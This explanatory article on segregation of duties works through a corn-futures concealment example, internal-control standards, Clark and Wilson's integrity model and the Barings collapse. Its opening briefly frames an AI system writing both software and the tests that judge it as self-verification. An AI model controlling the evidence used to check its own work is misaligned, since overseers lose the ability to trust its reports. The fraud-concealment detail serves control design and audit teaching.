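# Self-verification and segregation of duties in fraud, rogue trading and AI agents

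## How a trade is made, recorded and checked

Segregation of duties means having different people authorise, execute, record and check a transaction. Banks, companies and public offices use it to prevent fraud and catch mistakes. A cheque that needs two signatures is an everyday example. In a trading firm, the same practice separates the people who buy and sell from those who keep the books and move the cash.

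The opposite arrangement is self-verification, in which an agent produces or controls the evidence others use to judge its work. Examples are a trader who keeps the firm's record of her own trades and an AI system that writes both a piece of software and the tests meant to show that it works. Rogue trading, which is unauthorised trading that an employee hides from the firm, depends to some degree on self-verification, because a trader can hide a loss only by controlling or corrupting the records in which it would appear.

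### The three offices

Trading firms divide their staff by function into "offices". The front office consists of the traders and the sales staff who work with them. The back office confirms, settles and records the trades. Many firms also have a middle office, which measures risk and profit. In the Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), a handbook for US bank examiners, the middle office does some work that would otherwise fall to the back office and, like the back office, must be independent of the traders. Moore's *Plans of Action* (2002), an article for corporate treasurers, recommends that the front and back offices also report to different managers.

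Custody means holding cash or securities and having the power to release them. Either the back office has custody or an outside bank, called a custodian, has it on the firm's behalf. The Federal Reserve wants traders kept away from custody and from all receipts and payments.

### One trade, from order to valuation

Suppose a trader at a bank expects the price of corn to rise and decides to buy corn futures. OCC's *Futures Education*, a US clearing house's guide for beginners, defines a futures contract as a binding agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a later date for a price fixed at the outset. One corn contract on the Chicago exchange covers 5,000 bushels. The bank's managers have authorised her to hold up to 200 contracts, or one million bushels. If she holds that many, each one-cent change in the price per bushel changes the bank's profit by $10,000. The prices and deposits below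 are invented, but the procedures are ordinary.

**Order and execution.** On Monday morning the trader checks that the purchase falls within her limits and orders 200 contracts. The bank does not belong to the exchange, so the order goes through a futures broker. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, describes such a broker as a firm that takes customers' orders and collateral and can stand between them and the exchange's members. The exchange matches her order with sellers at $4.50 a bushel, and a clearing house then becomes the other party to each side of the trade. The whole process typically takes less than a millisecond, according to *A Counterparty for Every Trade*, an educational guide from Futures Fundamentals. The bank, the broker, the exchange and the clearing house now each hold a record of the purchase, and the trader can access only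 the bank's.

**Booking.** The trader then enters the trade in the bank's own records, and nobody outside the bank holds a copy of this entry. The ticket, on paper or on a screen, gives the time, contract, quantity, price and counterparty. Where traders key in their own trades, the Federal Reserve expects the back office to verify the details before final acceptance. The trader also keeps a blotter, a running list of her deals and her position, and calculates her profit as she trades. Those figures help her to trade, but the firm should not base its official profit-and-loss report on them. After booking, her only part in the processing is to check her position each day against the one the back office has calculated separately.

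**Confirmation.** The back office next gets the terms of the trade from the other side. When two banks deal directly, each sends the other a confirmation, addressed to a department independent of the trading room. For the corn trade, the back office uses the broker's confirmation, which shows 200 contracts bought at $4.50. A clerk compares it with the ticket and enters any difference in a register, and an officer with no part in trading resolves the difference. The Federal Reserve has examiners look for trades still unconfirmed after 15 days, and warns that in some markets a much shorter delay is a bad sign.

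**Margin.** Margin is the money that backs a futures position. The broker first collects an initial margin, a deposit against future losses, which here is $1,500 a contract or $300,000 in all. After that, cash moves every trading day. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, sets a single official settlement price for corn from the trading in the minute before 13:15. On Monday that price is $4.48, so the bank has lost two cents a bushel and pays $20,000. On Tuesday the price is $4.40 and the bank pays another $80,000. CME Group's *Money Calculations for CME-cleared Futures and Options* (2015) calls these payments settlement variation, or variation margin. A customer cannot postpone paying for a loss. One who fails to top up the account risks liquidation, a CME Group remedy in which the position is closed without the customer's consent. In Moore's view, someone outside the front office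 should make the payment, record it and report the position to management. The Federal Reserve likewise bars traders from controlling margin payments. The broker, the clearing house and the bank whose account the cash leaves all have records of the payment.

**Settlement** means both the daily payments just described and the final discharge of the contract. A futures contract ends either by delivery of the corn or by offset, which is an equal trade in the opposite direction. On Wednesday the trader offsets the position by selling 200 contracts at $4.35. That is five cents below Tuesday's settlement price, so the bank pays a last $50,000 and gets its $300,000 deposit back. The total loss is $150,000, or fifteen cents a bushel on a million bushels.

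**Reconciliation.** Every evening a back-office clerk compares the bank's books with records kept by others. The trader's position sheet must match the ledger, and the ledger must match the broker's statement. On Tuesday evening that statement shows 200 contracts held, $300,000 on deposit and $100,000 paid in variation margin. The clerk must not be the person who entered the trade. The Federal Reserve goes further and separates duties within the back office too. One person confirms trades and another reconciles them, and the staff who make accounting entries and the staff who handle payments report to different managers.

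**Valuation.** The middle office, or the back office if there is no middle office, calculates what the position is worth at current prices, which is called marking to market. At Tuesday's price, the position shows a loss of $100,000. The broker's cash demands add up to the same amount, which gives the bank a second source for the figure. Busy trading firms revalue daily, and the Federal Reserve expects even the least active to revalue monthly, using prices that do not come from the trader.

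### Hiding the loss

On Tuesday evening, with the position still open and the loss at $100,000, the trader decides to conceal the loss. She books a false sale of 200 contracts at $4.50, recorded as made on Monday morning. The bank's books now show no position and no loss. Comparing her price with Monday's trading range reveals nothing odd, because corn did trade at $4.50 that morning. But the false sale needs support at nearly every other stage.

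| Stage | What she must falsify or suppress | What still contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| Order and execution | An order and a match for the sale | The broker, exchange and clearing house have no such trade |
| Booking | A ticket for the sale | Nothing inside the bank |
| Confirmation | A broker's confirmation, or an excuse for its absence | The broker's list of Monday's trades |
| Margin | A reason for $400,000 in deposits and payments on a position that the books put at zero | Cash records at the broker and the bank |
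| Settlement | Wednesday's real sale at $4.35, which she must keep off the books | The broker's record of that sale |
| Reconciliation | The broker's statement, or the report that compares it with the ledger | The original statement |
| Valuation | Nothing more, since the middle office is valuing a position of zero | The running total of variation margin |

By Wednesday night the real position and the position in the books are both zero. A clerk who compares only the number of contracts will find that they match, even though the cash is $150,000 short.

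She could instead have left the purchase out of the books. The Federal Reserve describes a version of this for trades made directly with another party: the trader mails the original confirmation, destroys the copies and any reply that reaches her, and records the first contract only when she has an offsetting one to record with it. An independent department that received the replies would discover the concealment immediately. An unrecorded futures position also leads to demands for cash, known as margin calls, and Dattatreya and Kalmijn (2006) point out that these are the same whether or not the trader has reported the position to her firm.

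The trader could hide the missing $150,000 less conspicuously in an error account or a suspense account, blame the broker, and leave it there until someone presses her for an explanation. An error account holds trades made by mistake, such as a purchase entered as a sale, until the firm closes them and takes the gain or loss. A suspense account holds entries that staff cannot yet explain or place. Firms need both because mistakes happen daily and the books have to close each evening. To guard against misuse, the Federal Reserve asks for a log of discrepancies that a senior operations officer reviews regularly. It also asks for a register of trades that staff have made but not yet posted at the end of the day, with a close look at any unusual number of them.

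Or she could cancel the false sale before its confirmation falls due and book another in its place. The cancellations leave a record. *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), a notice from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, lists warning signs that include repeated cancellations or corrections by one trader, late confirmations, old unreconciled items, and margin calls that do not fit the trader's positions. Some firms let only middle- or back-office staff enter cancellations and corrections.

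It is hard to hide anything in corn futures because the price is public and cash changes hands every day. A contract negotiated privately between two firms can lack both features. CME Group explains that until the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most such forwards and swaps (private agreements on future prices or payments) had no official daily settlement price, and clients knew their daily gain or loss only from a theoretical model. An option written to suit one customer may still have no market price. Its value then depends on assumptions, above all about how much the underlying price will fluctuate, and a trader who supplies that assumption can understate a loss without forging any documents. The Federal Reserve names excessive reliance on traders' own inputs as a common weakness of revaluation.

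### Maker-checker, audits, rotation and leave

Maker-checker, one of several controls easily confused with segregation of duties, requires one person to enter a transaction and a different person to approve it. The rule applies to each entry separately, so the two people may sit side by side, do the same job and swap roles an hour later. Segregation of duties permanently assigns whole stages of the work to different people, and a bank can have either control without the other.

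Auditors do their checks afterwards. Internal auditors are employees of the firm who test whether its controls work and whether staff follow them. External auditors work for an outside accounting firm and give an opinion on the annual accounts. Both usually work from samples, so they might never examine the corn trade. But they can find that the clerk who reconciles the broker's statements has been getting them from the trader. The Federal Reserve expects auditors to return and make sure that the firm has fixed the faults they reported.

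Job rotation moves people between posts, so that a successor inherits the last holder's records and sees what was left in them. *Internal Control*, another handbook for examiners, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, lists it with separation of duties among typical controls. Rotation also carries a risk, because a clerk who becomes a trader knows which checks the back office makes and what would make it suspicious, and may still have a working password to its systems. FINRA therefore advises firms to withdraw the old access at once after such a move and to consider changing their monitoring procedures.

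Compulsory leave typically keeps an employee out of the building and the computer systems for ten consecutive trading days. FINRA's reasoning is that concealment takes continuous effort. If the trader still held her 200 contracts when she went on leave, the broker's statement would arrive every evening with a position that the books did not show, and she would not be there to explain it. The rule works only if someone else is able to do the reconciliation and does it while she is away. Moore recommends that a treasury always have more than one person who can fill each role, chiefly so that work continues through sickness and holidays, but compulsory leave also requires this cover.

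A second person can approve a trade without checking that it took place. Had the bank's maker-checker rule applied to the false sale, the approver could have signed after seeing that every field on the ticket was filled in and that the price was reasonable for Monday. To confirm the sale, he would have had to look at the broker's record, which the rule did not require. Even a well-designed procedure can fail here because, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency observes, capable and well-meaning staff get distracted, careless or tired. For much the same reason, the Federal Reserve requires its examiners to go beyond job descriptions and organisation charts and watch staff at work to see whether duties are separated in practice.

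## Why the work is split between people

The trader who lost money on corn had to falsify or suppress something at nearly every stage, and each falsehood disagreed with a record that somebody else held. The case for segregation of duties generalises from examples like hers:

1. Anyone who wants to hide a wrong must make the organisation's records false, either by adding an entry or by leaving one out.
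2. The wrong also leaves true traces elsewhere, such as a bank's record of a payment, and the false record disagrees with them.
3. Someone who had no part in the wrong will compare the false record with a true one.
4. That person will pursue the difference until evidence explains it.
5. Nobody can stop the comparison or bury its result.

If all five premises are true, the wrongdoing will come to light, and a clerk who knows they are true has little reason to attempt it.

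If a volunteer takes notes from a collecting tin before anyone has counted the money, the theft leaves no trace for an accountant to find, and the only remedy is a second person beside the tin. A checker can find an invented sale by looking for evidence of each entry in the books, but to find a missing sale she must start from the evidence and look for the entry. COSO, a committee of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, treats catching invented sales and catching missing ones as separate goals, which it calls validity and completeness. It suggests numbering approved sales orders in sequence, so that a gap shows that an order is missing.

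### Four conditions

The last three premises hold if the organisation arranges its work to meet four conditions. Suppose a purchasing clerk at a furniture maker invents a timber supplier, opens a bank account in its name and bills his employer $8,000 a month for timber that never arrives.

**Separate hands** means that the person who acts cannot write or alter the record of the act. At the furniture maker, the clerk places the orders and a foreman records the deliveries, so an invoice for goods that never arrived has no delivery record to match it. If the clerk could also record deliveries, he could enter a false one, and the order, delivery note and invoice would agree because he wrote all three. Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, had put one man in charge of both trading and settlement at its Singapore office.

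**Outside evidence** is evidence from a source that the person being checked does not control. Even an honest accountant with no ties to the clerk can fail to get it. If she doubts the supplier and calls the number printed on the invoice, she may reach the clerk's cousin. If she checks a public register instead, she will find that the company is not listed. A bank statement is outside evidence if the bank sends it straight to the accountant, but not if the clerk collects the post.

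**Follow-up** means that the checker looks for mismatches and pursues them until evidence explains them. Suppose a fraud leaves $24,000 less timber in stock than the books show. If the quarterly stocktake finds the gap but the storekeeper just writes "wastage" beside it, the fraud can continue. COSO defines a verification as a comparison together with some action when the items do not match. It also distinguishes between a supervisor checking that the clerk has filled in a reconciliation spreadsheet and a supervisor checking that someone has corrected or properly explained each difference. Only the second kind of review would catch the missing timber.

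**No joint control** means that the actor and the checker do not collude, and that nobody can act as both or overrule both. It fails if the clerk pays the foreman $2,000 a month to sign for deliveries, and economists have modelled when such a bribe is profitable. It also fails if the clerk learns the foreman's password and signs for the deliveries himself, or if the finance director owns the false supplier and tells the clerk and the foreman to keep quiet. In all these cases, the clerk, the foreman and the accountant still have properly separate job descriptions.

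Any one comparison could expose the clerk if it meets all four conditions, so he has to get past the delivery record, the stocktake, the register of companies and the bank's details of who owns the account. This gives the company a real advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on whether the comparisons fail separately or together.

### How much a repeated check is worth

Suppose the accountant compares invoices with deliveries at the end of each month and has a 50% chance of missing the false supplier each time. Suppose also that each miss has a separate cause, such as a hurried afternoon in March or a misfiled note in April. The chance that she misses him twelve months in a row is then (1/2)^12, or about 0.02%. On average, the clerk collects two payments, $16,000 in total, before she catches him.

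Now suppose that her misses all have one cause. There is a 50% chance that the clerk has found a way to forge delivery notes. If he has, she misses the fraud every month, and if he has not, she catches it the first time. Her overall miss rate is still 50%, but the chance that the fraud stays hidden for a year rises from 0.02% to 50%. The clerk's average takings over the year rise to six and a half payments, or $52,000.

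Most real checks lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that a lasting cause makes the check fail all year, and *m* the chance that it misses in any given month without such a cause. The chance of concealment for the whole year is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*¹². The table varies *q* while keeping the overall monthly miss rate at one half.

| Chance of a lasting cause (*q*) | Ordinary monthly miss rate (*m*) | Chance of a year's concealment |
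|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Repeating a check almost eliminates ordinary misses but does nothing about a lasting cause of failure, so even a 1% chance of such a cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Rereading the same forged notes, or having a second accountant read them, would leave the bottom row at 50%. Adding a stocktake with its own 50% chance of being useless all year, for reasons unrelated to the notes, would lower it to 25%.

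A breach of any of the four conditions tends to keep causing misses. A clerk who can enter deliveries in January can usually still do so in June, and a storekeeper who accepts "wastage" once will probably accept it again. Job rotation and compulsory leave help because they replace the person whose friendship or laziness caused the misses, but they do not help if the replacement receives the same forged notes.

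The assumption that misses are independent also fits mistakes better than fraud. A clerk's typing errors don't depend on how the accountant works, but a thief studies the accountant's checks and picks a method they miss, so an accountant who misses the theft one month is more likely to miss it the next. An organisation that measures a check by how many honest errors it catches will therefore tend to overestimate how well the check catches theft.

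### The Treasury Act and "internal check"

Governments divided this sort of work long before anyone set out the argument for it. Hellenistic Egypt had one body of officials to collect taxes and another to supervise the collectors. The US Congress created a much fuller scheme in the Act of 2 September 1789, which established the Treasury.

The Act gave the Treasurer custody of the public money but let him pay it out only on a warrant that the Secretary had drawn, the Comptroller had countersigned and the Register had recorded. He therefore needed three other officials to make any payment. His receipts for incoming money were also valid only if he wrote them on a warrant signed by the Secretary. The Register kept the accounts of receipts and spending but held no money. An Auditor examined the accounts of people who had handled public funds, then sent them with the vouchers to the Comptroller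 for a decision.

Congress also required the Treasurer to send his accounts to the Comptroller every quarter, and it let the Comptroller and the Secretary inspect the money whenever they liked. The Comptroller directed prosecutions of revenue officers who defaulted. The Treasurer had to post a $150,000 bond before taking office, and Congress set his salary later that month at $2,000 a year. The Act barred the department's officers from commerce and from buying public land or government securities. The penalty was $3,000, half of which went to any private person whose information led to a conviction.

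Of the four conditions, the absence of joint control was the hardest for this design to meet, because the Act made the Secretary head of the department in which all the other officers served. As a partial check, the Treasurer had to submit copies of his accounts to both houses of Congress on the third day of every session.

Auditing manuals of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries called the same practice "internal check". The firm arranges its bookkeeping so that each clerk's ordinary work tests another's, with no need for a special inspector. Auditors liked it because where internal check was good, they could examine a sample of entries and leave the rest. But by the reasoning in the table above, an auditor who relies on a firm's internal check can miss whatever that check misses.

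### Clark and Wilson's rules for computers

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned bookkeepers' practice into rules for computer systems. The US military's criteria for secure computers dealt mainly with who could read a document. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about who can change a record, and how.

In their model, users can change important records, such as a ledger, only by running approved programs. Each program must leave the records consistent if they were consistent before. At the furniture maker, a program might pay an invoice by reducing the cash balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. Clark and Wilson call the protected records *constrained data items* and the approved programs *transformation procedures*. Another kind of program, the *integrity verification procedure*,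 checks whether the records are currently valid.

Nine rules govern these parts, and the computer enforces four of them. It keeps a list of which programs may touch which records, and another of which users may run which programs on which records. It confirms each user's identity, and it lets only the person who certified a program change the list of its users. People must guarantee the other five rules by inspection. They certify that the verification procedures establish that the records are valid, and that each program takes the records from one valid state to another. They certify that a program given raw input, such as a typed invoice, either turns it into a valid record or rejects it, and that every program logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. They also certify that the list of users respects separation of duty, so that the clerk may run the ordering program, the foreman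 the delivery program and the accountant the payment program, but nobody may run more than one of the three.

The model also forbids the person who certifies a program to run it. This extends the separation of duties from the records to the programs that write them. A programmer who both certified and ran the payment program could make it send him money and record the payment as a timber purchase, without having to forge an invoice.

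The rules are good at keeping accurate records accurate, but they do less to ensure that records are accurate when first entered. The payment program can reject an invoice with no recorded delivery, but it relies on the foreman to check whether the lorry came and to report it honestly. A list of permissions also can't detect that two users have shared a password or split a bribe.

Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a three-day workshop in October 1987, which brought together professional computing societies and two US government bodies, the National Computer Security Center and the National Bureau of Standards. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop laid a foundation for further work on a model of information integrity.

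Specialists later disagreed about how strictly a computer should fix people's roles. Under a static rule, one clerk prepares payment vouchers and another issues cheques, permanently. Under a dynamic rule, any clerk may do either job, but never both for the same voucher. The dynamic rule suits a small office better, because three clerks can cover for one another. Nash and Poland, of a British security company, describe a dynamic commercial policy that a computer could apply efficiently but that the military criteria's mechanisms could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, yet it satisfied neither the military criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. The dynamic rule does have a weakness, because two clerks who regularly approve each other's vouchers can trade favours,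 and a permission list will not show this.

### What the official standards require

COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), a widely used American reference, asks managers to divide the work of recording, authorising and approving transactions and handling the related assets between different people. A manager who authorises credit sales should not also keep the record of what customers owe or handle their payments, because he could then create a fictitious sale that nobody would detect. Salespeople should not be able to change the price file or their own commission rates. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) keeps all seventeen of the framework's principles and tells firms to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs validating.

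US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which is issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the body that audits the government for Congress. GAO says this edition has been in force since the start of fiscal year 2026. In it, GAO asks agencies to separate authority, custody and accounting. For computer systems, GAO adds that no individual should control all the critical stages of a process or be able to override an automated one. This is close to Clark and Wilson's rule that the same person may not both certify and run a program.

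The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which is still current, tells banks not to give staff conflicting responsibilities, and to have someone independent watch any area where a conflict remains. The committee, an international group of banking supervisors, had earlier issued guidance on particular activities such as derivatives trading, but this paper covers everything a bank does, on or off its balance sheet.

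All three bodies emphasize dividing duties between people. COSO and GAO both warn that this reduces but cannot eliminate the risk of management override, in which a manager sets a control aside. Outside evidence gets less attention. COSO's definition of a verification requires a comparison and some follow-up, but does not itself require the items compared to come from different sources. A company could satisfy it by matching a clerk's forged delivery note to the same clerk's false invoice. The Federal Reserve's manual for trading firms has stricter rules on this point for confirmations and prices.

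### Cost, delay and blurred responsibility

A business with one bookkeeper cannot divide four duties among four people, and a second salary may cost more than any theft it would prevent. COSO accepts this, as does GAO for agencies short of staff, but both ask for alternative controls, often called compensating controls. If a salesperson needs access to the price file, COSO suggests that someone unconnected with sales periodically review which prices she changed and why. In a small firm, the owner can have the bank send statements to his home, read the list of payees himself, and ask an outside accountant to look at the books occasionally.

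These arrangements rely on outside evidence and follow-up instead of divided duties. They also catch fraud after it has happened, whereas divided duties might have prevented it. GAO wants agencies to consider preventive controls first and, where they cannot put one in place, to strengthen their detective controls and carry them out sooner. If the false timber supplier takes $8,000 a month, a reliable monthly review limits the loss to one payment, while an equally reliable year-end review allows twelve, or $96,000.

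Segregating duties doesn't always slow work, because some checks happen after the transaction. The corn trader bought without waiting for the back office, and confirmation and reconciliation came afterwards. Approvals before a transaction cause delay, and organisations usually limit them to large transactions or exceptions. In one of COSO's examples, a computer approves any invoice whose unit price is close enough to the price on the purchase order and sends the others to a person. In another, a purchasing manager reviews only purchases above $1 million. COSO points out that such a review caps the company's exposure but leaves other transactions uncovered. The clerk's monthly $8,000 invoices would fall below that threshold, and they would also pass the price comparison if he billed the nonexistent timber at the going rate.

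The objection that dividing work blurs responsibility seems to me the most serious of the three, because it suggests that a second person can make things worse. COSO expects a second person to raise the chance that someone finds an error. That is true if both people take as much care as they would alone. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 2% of payments wrong, and an attentive approver would catch nine in ten of those errors, leaving 0.2%. If the clerk grows careless because an approver will check, and gets 6% wrong, while the approver trusts the clerk and catches only half, 3% of payments go out wrong, which is more than if the clerk had worked alone.

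The usual remedy is to give the two people different tasks. The approver compares the invoice with the foreman's delivery record, notes which record he used, and reports any difference to a named person who has to settle it. He cannot do this work by trusting the clerk, and if a false invoice goes through, the company can see which comparison he skipped.

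## One person in charge of both trading and the records

To hide her loss on corn, the trader in the first example had to get past the clerks who confirmed her trades, reconciled the broker's statement and paid the margin. Nick Leeson, who traded futures for Barings in Singapore, also managed the clerks who did these jobs, so he controlled both the trading and the records.

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) is the fullest official account of why. On the day it was published, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told the Commons that the Barings trader Nick Leeson had declined to co-operate and that legal obstacles in Singapore had kept some documents from the investigators (Hansard, 1995). The Board could not establish Leeson's motives or whether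 he acted alone, but it had much better evidence of how the concealment worked.

### Barings and account 88888

Leeson went to Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He had authority to carry out clients' orders and, later, to do a kind of arbitrage that Barings called switching. The same futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Tokyo share prices, traded in both Osaka and Singapore, sometimes at slightly different prices. If Osaka stood at 19,000 and Singapore at 19,010, he could buy in Osaka, sell the same amount in Singapore and earn the ten points once the prices met, whichever way the market went. Matching every purchase with a sale should have kept the risk low.

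In July 1992 Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. The Singapore office's books listed it as an error account, but the system of Simex, the Singapore exchange, listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. London did not know about the account because Leeson had asked a systems consultant to remove it from the reports that Singapore sent electronically every day. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces the Board's tables, the account stayed out of those reports from about 8 July 1992 until the collapse two and a half years later. Because of that one change, staff in London could not have discovered the account from the daily reports, however carefully they read them.

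Leeson also had to hide the paper records of account 88888. The accounting system printed each customer statement in two parts, a white one for the customer and a blue one for the files. Drawing on a confidential report for the bank's administrators, Gleeson (1995) wrote in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* that the staff had standing instructions from Leeson to shred the blue copy for 88888 and give him the white one.

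Leeson used the account for his own speculation, for positions he had failed to match by the end of the day, and to make his authorised business look profitable through cross trades, in which one broker acts for both buyer and seller. Simex allowed a cross trade if the broker had called the price three times on the trading floor and nobody else had taken it. On 20 January 1995, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from the arbitrage account at 18,950. On Leeson's instructions, the settlement clerks then split the trade into smaller ones and entered prices that averaged 19,019. Each point was worth 500 yen a contract, so the extra 69 points moved about 240 million yen from the secret account to the arbitrage account. Five such trades in one week moved a net 2,245 million yen. The Barings company in Tokyo that owned the arbitrage account saw what looked like separate deals struck at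 different times of day.

An independent back office would have had the best chance of stopping this step. The exchange had recorded one trade at one price, and the clerks knew their own entries differed from that record, but they took orders from the man who wanted the discrepancy.

| Period | Profit reported to London | Actual result | Accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | loss of £21 million | £23 million |
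| 1994 | £28.5 million | loss of £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | loss of £619 million | £827 million |

Closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Leeson's managers had proposed a $720,000 bonus for his work in 1994.

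### Month-end entries and a false debt

A large negative balance on 88888 would have alarmed anyone who drew up monthly accounts, so Leeson had to bring it close to zero on each reporting date. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later High Court case, describes his methods. At the end of September 1992 he had a Barings company in London send him money, which arrived on 1 October, and he entered it in the account as received on 30 September. From February 1993 he had staff make false entries at most month-ends and reverse them the following day.

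Leeson also sold options without permission. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and the seller receives a payment, called a premium, at the outset. The premiums were real money that he could credit to account 88888 at once, while any losses came later.

At the end of December 1994, Leeson concealed the deficit with a false trade, which made the books show that the American investment firm Spear, Leeds & Kellogg owed Barings 7.778 billion yen, about $83 million. In the new year the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, noticed that the debt was unpaid. Leeson showed them a falsified confirmation of it, and later produced fake evidence that the money had reached the Singapore company's client account at Citibank. Barings' managers heard two conflicting explanations. One was that Leeson had arranged a private option deal between the American firm and a French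 bank's Tokyo office, which would have been unauthorized trading. The other was that his back office had sent the $83 million to the wrong party by mistake. *Not Just One Man* contains no sign that management acted on either explanation.

### Margin and the money from London

False entries could remove a loss from the books, but Simex still required cash. Each day the Singapore company sent the exchange a list of clients' positions by code number, and a program called SPAN calculated the initial margin, or deposit, due on them. If one client has bought 10,000 contracts and another has sold 10,000, each owes a deposit because either might fail to pay. If the exchange treats them as one client, the positions cancel and no deposit is due. Leeson arranged for the position in account 88888 to be offset in this way against the arbitrage account of the Barings company in Tokyo, so Simex calculated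 too little margin.

Leeson still had to pay for losses as they occurred, despite the netting. At first he used spare customer money, which was available because Simex required his company to collect more margin from customers than it had to deposit with the exchange. By early 1994 this was not enough, and he began asking London for US dollars without linking the requests to particular customers.

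London paid the Singapore office's requests for margin money, although most of those made from November 1994 were for round sums, divided equally between clients' positions and the bank's own. Genuine margin calls on two unrelated sets of positions would almost never match, and the Board thought an equal split on most days "beyond all possibility". In February 1995 a settlements clerk from London found out that a clerk in Singapore, who knew the total needed each day, invented a breakdown that added up to it.

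At the end of 1993, London had sent £22 million that it could not match to any known position. By 24 February 1995, that amount had reached £306 million. Barings sent about £760 million to Singapore in total, more than twice the bank's capital, according to the administrators' documents reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995).

About 70% of this went out in January and February 1995. Leeson had been selling pairs of options, known as straddles, that made money only if the Nikkei stayed between about 19,000 and 20,000. On 17 January an earthquake struck Kobe. Three days later he bought 10,814 futures contracts, either because he thought the market had overreacted or because he hoped to push it back up. On 23 January the index fell 1,000 points to 17,950, and he kept buying.

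| Contract | Position reported at the end of February 1995 | Actual position in account 88888 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 futures | 30,112 bought, with matching sales | 61,039 bought, unmatched |
| Japanese government bond futures | 15,940 sold, with matching purchases | 28,034 sold, unmatched |
| Euroyen (interest rate) futures | 601 sold, with matching purchases | 6,845 sold, unmatched |
| Nikkei 225 options | none | 70,892 sold |

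Leeson was buying contracts in both Osaka and Singapore, but managers in London believed that he had sold an amount in Singapore equal to what he had bought in Osaka. The two positions therefore added to each other's losses instead of offsetting them. A quarter of the eventual loss came on one day. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

### The audit of August 1994

Barings' internal auditors had noticed the danger six months before. They examined the Singapore company from 19 July to 1 August 1994, and in their report described Leeson's control of both the front and back offices as "an excessive concentration of powers". They warned that he could override the controls, and advised the bank to stop him from supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, and signing off the Simex and bank reconciliations.

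Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but he gave up none of them. The auditors had also asked for an experienced person to run the back office, and senior managers replied that there was too little work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even one who took on some compliance duties. Nobody senior in London checked what had happened. According to *Collapse of Barings*, a history of the case by Singapore's National Library Board, the bank left Leeson in place because of his experience and the profits he had brought in. Those profits were a product of his control over the books, so Barings was relying on his own records when it let him go on keeping them.

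It is hard to say exactly what following the advice would have saved. By the end of December 1994 the accumulated loss was £208 million, against recorded group capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if it had discovered the position then. A new head of settlements starting in September would have had four months to find it. She would have found a Simex statement for a large account that the exchange listed as a London client, and a call to London would have established that London had no such client.

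### Whether the other checks should have been enough

Barings had plenty of ways to catch Leeson without a separate back office, and some people have concluded that his double role mattered less than it seems. London's treasury could add up the cash it sent. Its managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, yet they held only about £31 million of collateral from those clients, and the credit committee never formally considered the lending. The supposedly riskless arbitrage was earning an extraordinary share of the group's profit. Osaka published positions every week, so rival traders could see how much Barings had bought there. The consultant had removed account 88888 from the daily reports but not from the margin file. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, a Risk.net article, describes the Singapore inspectors' finding that London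 received details of margin calls on all the trades every day for three years.

The High Court in London gave this view some support in 2003, when it ruled on a claim by the Singapore company against Deloitte & Touche, its auditors for 1992 and 1993. The judge held that it was usual for one person to run both offices at a small Singapore broker, and that this had only minimally increased the risk of unauthorised trading. He found the auditors negligent on other grounds, including their acceptance of the payment backdated from October to September. But he found that reasonably diligent managers would have prevented or detected the fraud, and he cut the damages by between 50% and 80% for the company's own fault. In his view, the managers' failings had become so serious by the end of April 1994 that the auditors' negligence no longer counted in law as a cause of the loss.

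The judge's finding about small brokers concerns only the risk that the auditors should have seen in 1992 and 1993, when the Singapore company had just begun to trade for itself. He also held that their procedures would have detected any unauthorised trading unless somebody fraudulently brought the balances to zero. Only someone with control of the books could do that every month, and Leeson's second job gave him that control. A trader without it might have been as willing to speculate, but he would have needed a clerk's help to hide the results.

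Leeson's double role also weakened checks that should have been independent of him. The bank's risk reports used his figures, so they showed matched positions and reassured the committee that watched market risk. The bank also relied on Leeson to help explain discrepancies he had caused. Late in 1994, London's managers became worried enough to ask for a full reconciliation of the client loans, and they gave the job to Jones and Leeson. When Simex wrote on 11 January 1995 about a margin shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888, Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

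So the other checks should have been enough. They failed largely because there was no separate back office, but also because London did not follow up on evidence it already had. It could have added up the cash without asking Leeson anything.

Leeson thought his position had made the difference. The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* reproduced an account in which he recalled having one foot on the dealing floor while in charge of the back-office staff: "I could see the whole picture, and it was so easy."

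### What the authorities changed after Barings

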